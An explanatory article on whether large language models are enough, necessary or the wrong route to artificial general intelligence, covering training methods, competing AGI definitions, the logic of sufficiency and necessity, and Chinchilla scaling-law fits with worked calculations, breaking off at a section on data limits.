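# Are large language models sufficient, necessary, or the right route to artificial general intelligence?

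## What counts as a large language model, and what counts as AGI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about whether better LLMs will become AGI, whether AGI needs a language model at all, and whether the money and talent now going into LLMs would achieve more elsewhere.

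Some of that disagreement is about how the technology works and what it will do next, but much of it arises because people often mean different systems by "LLM" and use different criteria for "AGI".

### How a language model learns

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The measure of error, or loss, over a text of T tokens is

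L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. This first and broadest phase is pretraining, and scaling laws describe how its loss falls as models, data and computing power grow.

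Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the right answers. This is called self-supervised learning, and critics of LLMs do not necessarily object to it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) credits it with the rise of the GPT models and recommends more of it. One co-author is Yann LeCun, the deep-learning pioneer who left Meta to found a company that builds an alternative to LLMs. LeCun and his co-authors disagree with the LLM approach about what the network should predict, preferring compact internal representations of a situation to tokens.

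Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each vector, compares the current query with the available keys, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. A small second network then transforms each vector separately. The last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

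A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions, so developers put it through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with higher rewards more likely. In the older form of this training, the reward reflects which of two answers people prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program determines the reward by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that passed.

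This changes the goal of training from closely matching existing text, as in pretraining, to producing any solution that earns a verifiable reward, including one that no person ever wrote. Anyone who argues that LLMs can only imitate their training text therefore has to specify which phase of training they mean.

After training, a model can still adapt to material in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if the prompt shows three words of an invented code with their translations, the model may translate a fourth. The adaptation disappears once the material leaves the prompt. The model can also use tools. It writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software runs the search or calculation and adds the result to the prompt.

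The software that arranges all this is called the harness, and it can greatly affect how well a model performs. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. Anyone who says what "the LLM" can do therefore has to decide whether the harness counts as part of it.

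### How far the name stretches

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a clear example of an LLM in the narrow sense. It learned only by predicting the next token in text, and people used it more or less as it came out of pretraining.

A reasoning model of 2026 still has a transformer at its core and emits one token at a time, but most of what surrounds that core is new. The model takes in images as well as text, and reinforcement learning has trained it to write out long chains of working before it answers. A software harness lets it browse the web, run programs and operate a computer for hours. "LLM-based system" is a more exact name for all this. Goldfeder and colleagues write of "LLMs and LMMs" (large multimodal models), but most people call both LLMs.

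Robot controllers stretch the term "large language model" further. Engineers take a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, and then train it on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. The resulting controller receives camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs movements. In some designs the movements are extra tokens in the vocabulary, so the model still predicts the next token. Other designs add a separate module that produces continuous motion. The controller shares its architecture with GPT-3 and was also pretrained on text, but its output need not be language.

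Arguments that hold for GPT-3 may not apply to the other two. In a February 2026 speech, reported in the Hindustan Times article *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun said that "we cannot reach human-level intelligence by training only on text". This claim is about LLMs in the narrow sense, and a developer whose model trains on video could accept it without changing course. He also said that generative approaches to understanding the real world should be abandoned. That claim covers multimodal systems too and needs a separate argument. If a robot controller of this kind one day matched an animal's skill, supporters of LLMs could claim the success because the controller grew out of a language model, and critics could claim it because the controller needed so much that language models lack.

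### Four definitions of AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither of them had named a definition or a test.

The economic definition of AGI is the best known. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns something people care about, but nobody has settled how to measure it. Goldfeder and colleagues call it impossible to assess, because an evaluator would have to test against a list of tasks that keeps growing. Individual results are mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business workflows, while Live Science's *OpenAI claims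 we've entered the AGI era* noted that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor had on an independent test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Neither test shows whether an employer could hand over a whole job to Astra.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit, which is easier to measure than work. Profit is a poor proxy for intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The profit definition may also no longer matter. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that a fixed term has replaced the AGI trigger in OpenAI's contract, and that Brockman told reporters AGI was now more of a concept belonging to the company's mission.

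The iPhone objection comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a psychometric definition instead. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, weights each at 10%, and measures them with tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give to people. A total score of 100% means AGI.

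| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

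Of the 30-point rise, 10 points come from sight and hearing, which GPT-4, as the team scored it, did not have at all. Part of the progress of "LLMs" on this scale therefore comes from extending the term to models that can also process images and sound. The more interesting result is that both models scored zero for memory storage, meaning that neither could retain something new from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and search tools as workarounds that hide this gap. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

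Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and other weights would give other totals. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so GPT-5's 57% describes a model several generations old and should not be used to judge the systems of late 2026.

Both definitions so far concern what a system can do. François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. He calls this "skill-acquisition efficiency" and measures it over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how far the new task lies from that practice. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after ten million games and the other after fifty. On Chollet's definition, the second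 is far more intelligent. An LLM starts at a disadvantage under this definition because its pretraining counts as a huge amount of experience. The ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles to try to cancel the advantage that such experience gives. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the latest version as a "lowest common denominator across novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation". However, efficiency is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed level that counts as AGI. ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but expressly declined to call the model AGI.

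In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of experts the most demanding of the four definitions. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. No human comes near this standard, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure against one educated person and exclude the pooled expertise of everybody. A system could therefore score 100% on their measure and still fail the institute's standard in dozens of professions.

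The median expert on the panel gave an 80% probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, put the date at 2050. An expert could give that answer and still hold that AGI in Brockman's sense exists today, although the forecast appears to contradict him when quoted without its definition. Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites survey results in which the median date is 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though the two describe nearly the same machine abilities.

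Aguilera Briones also used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance could support it. The psychometric and learning-based definitions did not, and the economic one was inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence about later models. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss, because the definitions measure different things and better models will not change that.

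### LeCun's cat and the word "general"

LeCun's favourite evidence that AI is not close to human level is that "we still don't have a robot that can do what a cat can do." He said this in a February speech reported by the Hindustan Times, adding that he meant basic physical understanding and control, not high-level reasoning. Someone who thinks of AGI as the ability to solve problems that can be set and answered on paper could agree with him and still maintain that AGI is here.

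The definitions differ on whether AGI requires physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work, so a system could meet either threshold while controlling a robot badly. OpenAI's Charter makes no such exception, and much valuable work is physical. LeCun's objection still partly applies under the narrower definitions, because physical understanding is partly cognitive. Even the psychometric battery includes tasks in which a system must judge whether a video shows something physically possible. If LeCun is right that LLMs lack this understanding, tests that involve no robot should reveal it.

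He would rather drop the term AGI altogether, mainly because he thinks humans are not general. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution fitted people to a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are missing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history but loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, which suggests that humans are bad at chess and that he is good only by human standards.

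A second reason is the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every possible problem. The paper infers that, with finite resources, a system that spreads itself over all tasks will perform worse than specialized systems, so a literally general intelligence is not feasible. Definitions limited to what humans can do avoid this problem, but in the paper's view the intelligence they describe should not be called "general".

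Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, brains are general in the same way computers are, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn in principle and LeCun is describing what it manages in practice. Neither claim establishes how far any machine is from human ability.

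The proposed replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. It is measured by how fast the system learns. This keeps Chollet's emphasis on learning but drops his use of humans as the benchmark. The goal is hardly more modest than AGI, since "any task humans can do" is at least as broad as the definitions it is meant to replace, and the paper leaves open what makes a task useful. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite change, dropping "intelligence" and keeping "generality", understood as performance across a whole distribution of tasks. Somebody still has to choose those tasks, and a distribution made up of written problems will make a language model look more general than it is.

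## Three different claims: enough, needed, and the wrong route

People who ask whether LLMs "lead to" AGI may have any of three claims in mind. The sufficiency claim is that a stated kind of LLM, improved in stated ways, would become AGI. The necessity claim is that nobody can, or in practice will, build AGI without an LLM. The wrong-route claim is that developers would reach AGI sooner, or build a better AGI, if they put the effort now going into LLMs into something else.

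"Necessary" and "sufficient" have their usual logical meanings here. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, opening a locked door without force requires the key. The key may still not be sufficient, because the door may also have a bolt.

In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made both claims about an earlier technology, proposing that a "physical symbol system" is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes such a system as much like a digital computer. Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* quotes their definitions of the two terms. Necessity means that every generally intelligent system will prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and sufficiency means that any symbol system "of sufficient size can be organized further" to show general intelligence.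 That wording makes the sufficiency claim very hard to test, because a defender can answer any failure by saying that the program was too small or badly organized. Claims about LLMs have the same weakness when they don't specify how large the model may become and what developers may add to it.

### Which LLM, which AGI, by when

Two invented examples show that "LLMs will become AGI" can mean different things. The first is that a transformer trained only to predict text, and used without tools, would score 100% on the psychometric test of Hendrycks and colleagues if it were large enough. The second is that a transformer trained on text and images, then with reinforcement learning, and run in a harness with stored notes, will meet the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter standard by 2032. A proof that text cannot teach enough about the physical world would refute the first claim but barely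 affect the second. A shortage of electricity could make the second claim false, but it would not affect the first, which sets no date or budget.

A sceptic needs to be equally specific. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that AI could be catastrophic even if LLMs never become powerful enough to transform the world. One reader replied that "LLMs" was too coarse a category and listed three distinct targets of doubt:

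- **The present model made bigger.** The current setup will never reach AGI, whatever its size.
- **The training objective.** A transformer that learns by language modelling will never reach AGI, but a transformer with other data or another objective will.
- **The architecture.** A language model built on the transformer will never reach AGI, but a language model with some other design or training process will.

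People who doubt the objective and people who doubt the architecture both reject a transformer that learns by language modelling. Those who blame the objective would keep the transformer and change what it learns to do, while those who blame the architecture could keep language modelling and replace the transformer. Another reader accepted more or less all three doubts but thought text "definitely rich enough" to learn from. LeCun is a sceptic for nearly the opposite reason, because he thinks text is not enough.

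Whether a language model is enough depends as much on what is added to it as on the model itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that the meaning of an improvement depends on whether it came from more computation, a change to the trained model, or access to the products of earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC Prize's puzzles came from a change of harness, the software around the model, so it doesn't support the claim that the model alone is enough.

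The answer also depends on what AGI means, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes this point furthest. It argues that generality is always relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a set of tasks and how often each one comes up. On this view, high scores on the tasks people now give LLMs are evidence of competence on those tasks but not of generality over all possible tasks, and a forecast of AGI without a specified distribution has no formal meaning. This is a good reason to specify the tasks, but a poor argument against LLMs in particular, because it applies equally to people.

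### Possible in principle, and possible with what there is

Many disputes about sufficiency mix up whether something could happen with whether anyone can afford it. Let R be the smallest amount of computing power with which a given kind of LLM would meet a given definition of AGI, and let R be infinite if no amount would do. Let B(t) be the computing power that developers can afford by date t. Then

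- the LLM is sufficient in principle if R < ∞;
- the LLM is sufficient in practice by date t if R ≤ B(t).

This is a simplification, since the model also needs enough data, and more data can partly make up for less computing power, or the reverse. It still shows that "LLMs will not become AGI" covers two separate beliefs, and Byrnes finds both among people who share his doubts. Some have a theory of what powerful AI requires and think LLMs lack the right design, which makes R infinite. Others extrapolate from current performance and expect the world to run out of data or computing power before LLMs become AGI, which makes R larger than B(t). A cheaper way of making chips should change the second group's minds but not the first group's.

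Even if R ≤ B(t), another approach could reach AGI before LLMs do. Byrnes acknowledges that several routes may be viable. For that case he offers a weaker version of his position, that LLM progress may merely slow enough for another approach to overtake it.

The claim that LLMs are necessary can also be made in principle or in practice. In principle, it means that any possible AGI must include an LLM, which is hard to defend because human brains have general intelligence without one. The practical claim is that nobody will build AGI without an LLM within some stated period, perhaps because no other method will attract enough money or learn enough from the available data. This is far more plausible, but it is as much about economics and research as about intelligence.

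### How the claims combine

Whether one of these claims is true does not determine whether the others are. The table gives a consistent position for every combination. The wrong-route claim here is about where the next unit of effort should go.

| Enough? | Necessary? | Wrong route? | A consistent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Larger LLMs would become AGI and so would other designs, but LLMs will get there first. |
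| Yes | No | Yes | Larger LLMs would become AGI, but another design would be cheaper or safer. |
| No | Yes | No | AGI needs an LLM and something more, and the LLM is still the part that most needs work. |
| No | Yes | Yes | AGI needs an LLM and something more. Today's LLMs are good enough for their part, so the money should go to the rest. |
| No | No | No | LLMs would not become AGI and AGI could do without them, but using them as a component or research tool is the fastest way to it. |
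| No | No | Yes | LLMs would not become AGI, and work on them delays the design that would. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Only LLMs would become AGI, and making them larger is the quickest way. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Every AGI must contain an LLM. Scale alone would be enough, but a new kind of memory would achieve the same for less. |

If "wrong route" instead means that developers should abandon LLMs, the claims are no longer fully independent. If AGI is impossible without an LLM, abandoning LLMs cannot bring it sooner.

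Human data was sufficient but unnecessary for building a superhuman Go program. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares two such programs in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). AlphaGo started from records of human games, AlphaZero started without any, and both became better than any person. AlphaZero was also the better player, so starting from human data was not the best method. However, Go has exact rules, and a program can play itself millions of times with a clear result for each game. Most cognitive work offers nothing comparable, so AlphaZero does not show that AGI could also start without human data.

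When people call LLMs necessary, they may mean only that LLMs are necessary to one plan. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called this kind of condition an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose an LLM combined with a new memory system would be AGI. The LLM would not be enough alone, and the combination would fail without it, but some other combination might work without an LLM. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, makes the stronger claim that LLMs are "necessary but insufficient" for AGI itself. To establish that, he would have to show that his own combination works and rule out every combination without an LLM.

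Whether LLMs are the wrong route also depends on a person's goals. Byrnes guesses, though not very confidently, that work on scaling LLMs displaces work on new algorithms, so a pause in scaling would probably bring powerful AI sooner. If the goal is to get there quickly, that makes LLMs the wrong route. But Byrnes wants powerful AI to come later, so for him the delay is an advantage. He would also be slightly less worried if LLMs were enough. In a reply to a reader, he explains that he expects the systems that do reach AGI to rely much more heavily on reinforcement learning, which he thinks makes AI less safe.

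### Indirect sufficiency

LLMs would be indirectly sufficient for AGI if LLM-based systems never became AGI but invented or built something that did. The familiar choice between "LLMs will become AGI" and "LLMs are a dead end" leaves out this possibility. If LLMs are indirectly sufficient, a critic can be right about every permanent limitation of LLMs and still be wrong to conclude that they do not lead to AGI.

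One commenter on Byrnes's post gave an early version. He expected LLMs and a great deal of human effort to produce an unspecified improvement, "LLMs++", before LLMs levelled off, and the process then to repeat. He thought an automated search through millions of ideas might find the necessary changes to the algorithm. Another commenter argued that LLMs would hasten AGI by speeding up coding, writing and research, even if AGI worked quite differently. Byrnes replied that he put LLM assistants in the same category as programming libraries and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which make researchers more productive but which nobody would say are going to produce AGI.

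His reply shows why the definition has to exclude ordinary help. Electricity will contribute to AGI too, but nobody calls it indirectly sufficient. The claim has content only if LLM-based systems do research that people would not have done nearly as soon without them, and that research is enough to finish developing AGI. Anyone making the claim also needs to specify how much human effort it allows, because "LLMs plus thousands of researchers will produce AGI" is much weaker than "LLMs will produce it on their own".

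Whether sufficiency is direct or indirect can also depend on the definition of AGI. Suppose an employer gives an LLM-based system a task it cannot do, and the system designs, trains and runs a new AI that does it. Under a definition based on completed work, the original system has arguably done the task, so this could count as direct sufficiency. Under Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system learns, only the new AI has shown the relevant ability, so the same events could count as indirect sufficiency.

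### What would refute each claim

A single AGI that contained no LLM would refute the necessity claim. If LLM-based systems had designed that AGI, people could still argue that nobody would have built it without LLMs, but that would be a different claim, about history.

No number of AGIs containing an LLM could prove that AGI requires one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with the example of Lambert, who attends only good seminars. Perhaps his contributions make the seminars good, or perhaps he is good at choosing them. Likewise, the first ten AGIs might all contain LLMs because intelligence requires them, or because every laboratory that could afford to build an AGI started with an LLM.

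Unlike necessity, sufficiency can be established by a single success, though only for the kind of system that succeeded. A failure shows much less. If a model falls short of AGI, the result shows that the computing power used to train it was not enough for that design. It does not show that no amount would be enough, or that the same model would fail after more reinforcement learning. To refute sufficiency in principle, a critic needs an argument that applies at every scale, such as a proof that the design cannot represent or learn something AGI requires. Sufficiency in practice is easier to refute, because developers can build the specified system on the specified budget and see whether it reaches AGI by the deadline. If a claim allows any additions at any date, no experiment can refute it. Such a claim is also nearly empty, since the "addition" could be a complete AGI of another kind that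 uses the LLM only for a minor task.

Neither success nor failure by LLMs would settle the wrong-route claim. If an LLM becomes AGI in 2035, an alternative might have done so in 2031 with the same money, and if LLMs fail, the alternative might have failed too. Supporting the claim requires naming an alternative and estimating what each approach would achieve, on a common measure, with equal resources. Researchers can run such comparisons on a small scale, but a method that does better with little computing power may do worse with a lot. Critics of LLMs can fairly complain that nobody has spent comparable sums on the alternatives, but for the same reason they cannot show that the alternatives would have done better.

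### Three inferences that fail

**It is invalid to infer "useless" from "not sufficient".** Something that cannot produce a result alone may still contribute to it, as flour does to bread. Patel borrows a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but Patel argues that civilization could not have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them. The comparison shows that a temporary method can be indispensable, but not that LLMs are such a method. They could instead be like airships, which carried passengers before aeroplanes did but did not develop into them.

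A critic can repair the argument by adding a premise. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and asserts that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. If that were true, LLMs would contribute very little directly, although they might still help people do the research. The evidence for the premise is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues found that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 could store new memories, which fits the post's view of continual learning. But they also found that on-the-spot reasoning, which bears on generalization, improved sharply from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

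**From "not sufficient" to "AGI is far off".** The form is: *L will not produce G, therefore G will not come soon.* This leaves out every other way of producing G. The chance of AGI by a given date is the sum of two parts:

P(AGI by t) = P(an LLM becomes AGI by t) + P(only something else becomes AGI by t)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an LLM will reach AGI by a certain date and a 20% chance that only another approach will, for a total of 50%. If she then learns that no LLM will succeed by that date, her estimate falls to about 29% (20 of the remaining 70 points). Doubts about LLMs are a reason to expect AGI later, but how much later depends on the alternatives.

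Byrnes, who shares those doubts, wrote in 2023 that he could rule out world-transforming AI for that year and probably the next, and that his uncertainty should grow after that. He thought 10 or 20 years was plenty of time for researchers to invent, refine and scale up new techniques. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds that laboratories could quickly apply the computing power they already own to a new method. To conclude that AGI is far off, a sceptic needs a separate reason to think the missing ideas will be hard to find.

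**From "still improving" to "sufficient".** Even if L gets better every year, it may never reach G. A quantity can rise forever without passing a limit, as the series ½, ¾, ⅞ does, which never reaches 1. L can also improve at something other than what G requires. In a June 2026 note, Byrnes regretted having said that LLMs would "plateau" and offered chess engines as a better comparison. Each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but none of them is going to take over the world. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, chess engines would stay at 50% however well they played. *A Bear Case*, a forecast from the period of GPT-4.5, likewise expects AI to keep progressing but holds that no known way of improving the models is enough for AGI.

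The mistake is older than LLMs. Mitchell traces the criticism to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies a similar objection to modern tests, arguing that higher scores do not show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence because the available benchmarks do not cover all of them.

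These objections defeat the inference, but its conclusion may still be true. A trend can be good evidence when it measures the abilities that the chosen definition requires. Developers also keep extending LLMs to whatever the models do badly, whereas nobody is trying to teach the chess engine Stockfish about sport. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, this worked for hearing but not for storing new memories.

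## What the defenders of scaling claim

Defenders of scaling start from the finding that a model's prediction error falls when developers make it larger and train it on more text. The error falls smoothly enough for developers to estimate it before the training run. Defenders disagree about how much this implies. Some treat falling error as a sign of growing intelligence, some expect today's training methods to produce AGI within a few years, and some hold that AGI has already arrived.

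### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known description of the regularity dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), and fitted this formula to the losses:

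L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure, for example, which word follows "she opened the". A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

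To test their results, Hoffmann and colleagues built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
≈ 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to N × D, so ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens require about 100 times as much. The predicted loss is then 1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856 ≈ 1.814.

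Whether that gain looks small or large depends on how it is measured. The total loss falls by only 6%, and the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from about 14% to about 16%. But on this fit no model could get the loss below 1.69, and the part of the loss above that floor halves.

The formula also shows how to spend a budget. Adding 1% to N removes about α per cent of the size penalty, and adding 1% to D removes about β per cent of the data penalty. On a fixed budget, more of one means less of the other, so the best split is the point at which both steps are worth the same:

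α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same computing power to train a quarter as many parameters on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, over seven points higher than Gopher.

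### Later fits of the same curve

The 2022 values are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, refitted the formula, and found E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed.

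The error shows up in the budget condition. With the 2022 values, the two sides at Chinchilla's size are 0.028 and 0.046, which means that Chinchilla should have had far more text. As Besiroglu and colleagues noticed, those values recommend about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20. With the new values, both sides come to about 0.028, so the formula and the model finally agree. The predicted losses change as well:

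| Model | Loss, 2022 fit | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Ten times both | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.853 | 1.892 |
| Unlimited parameters and tokens (E) | 1.690 | 1.817 |

The 2022 forecast for the larger model, 1.814, is slightly below the refit's estimate of E, the lowest value it allows for any model. This shows how loosely the data determine E, but it is not a flat contradiction, because the refit's estimate has a standard error of 0.03.

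*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) obtained almost the same values as the refit. These values imply that each halving of the part of the loss above the floor takes about 49 times as much computing power. The paper also found that more flexible statistical methods, such as a small neural network, fitted the results better than the Chinchilla formula did.

The uncertainty grows quickly as the curve is extended. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard method's answer. When extended to 300 times the largest run, the curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss. Some of that spread comes from poor fitting, which better software can reduce. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the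 best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

This matters because whether LLMs are sufficient in practice depends on whether developers can afford the computing power needed. Even if everybody agreed on the loss at which an LLM would become AGI, published curves could leave the required computing power uncertain by more than a factor of 100, the size of the step in the worked example.

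The curve alone also doesn't establish a permanent limit on performance. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) ran 117 experiments on programming text, where the Chinchilla formula put the floor, the loss that further scaling can't remove, at about 0.22. A rival formula put the floor at zero and fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. The paper acknowledges that the real test is how well each formula predicts much larger runs.

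### Why lower loss is not the same as more ability

Even an exact forecast of loss would not be a forecast of abilities, because loss is an average over all tokens and an ability may depend on very few of them. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, a model more than twice its size, on 16 kinds of text. Chinchilla predicted 14 of them better, but Jurassic-1, despite its worse overall record, was better at predicting mathematics problems and a collection of technical chat logs.

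A model's ability to complete a task can also improve suddenly while its accuracy on each step improves gradually. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 82% of the time. To predict such a jump, a forecaster needs to know how accuracy on that kind of step depends on loss, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't describe.

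What developers do after pretraining also matters. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC Prize's puzzles, and pretraining loss cannot explain the gap because the same model produced both.

OpenAI still treats loss as central. In a November 2026 essay, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. In the Chinchilla example, the hundredfold increase in computing power lowers perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing OpenAI's own measurements gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and considers perplexity a good candidate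 for one way to compare models.

OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It wants developers to set thresholds using perplexity and other tests, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each one. This use assumes only that better predictors tend to be more capable, which is a much weaker claim than that a good enough predictor would be AGI. Like an IQ score, which compares a person with other people, perplexity compares one model with another on a chosen body of text. It does not show how close either model comes to meeting any of the four definitions of AGI.

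### The data limit

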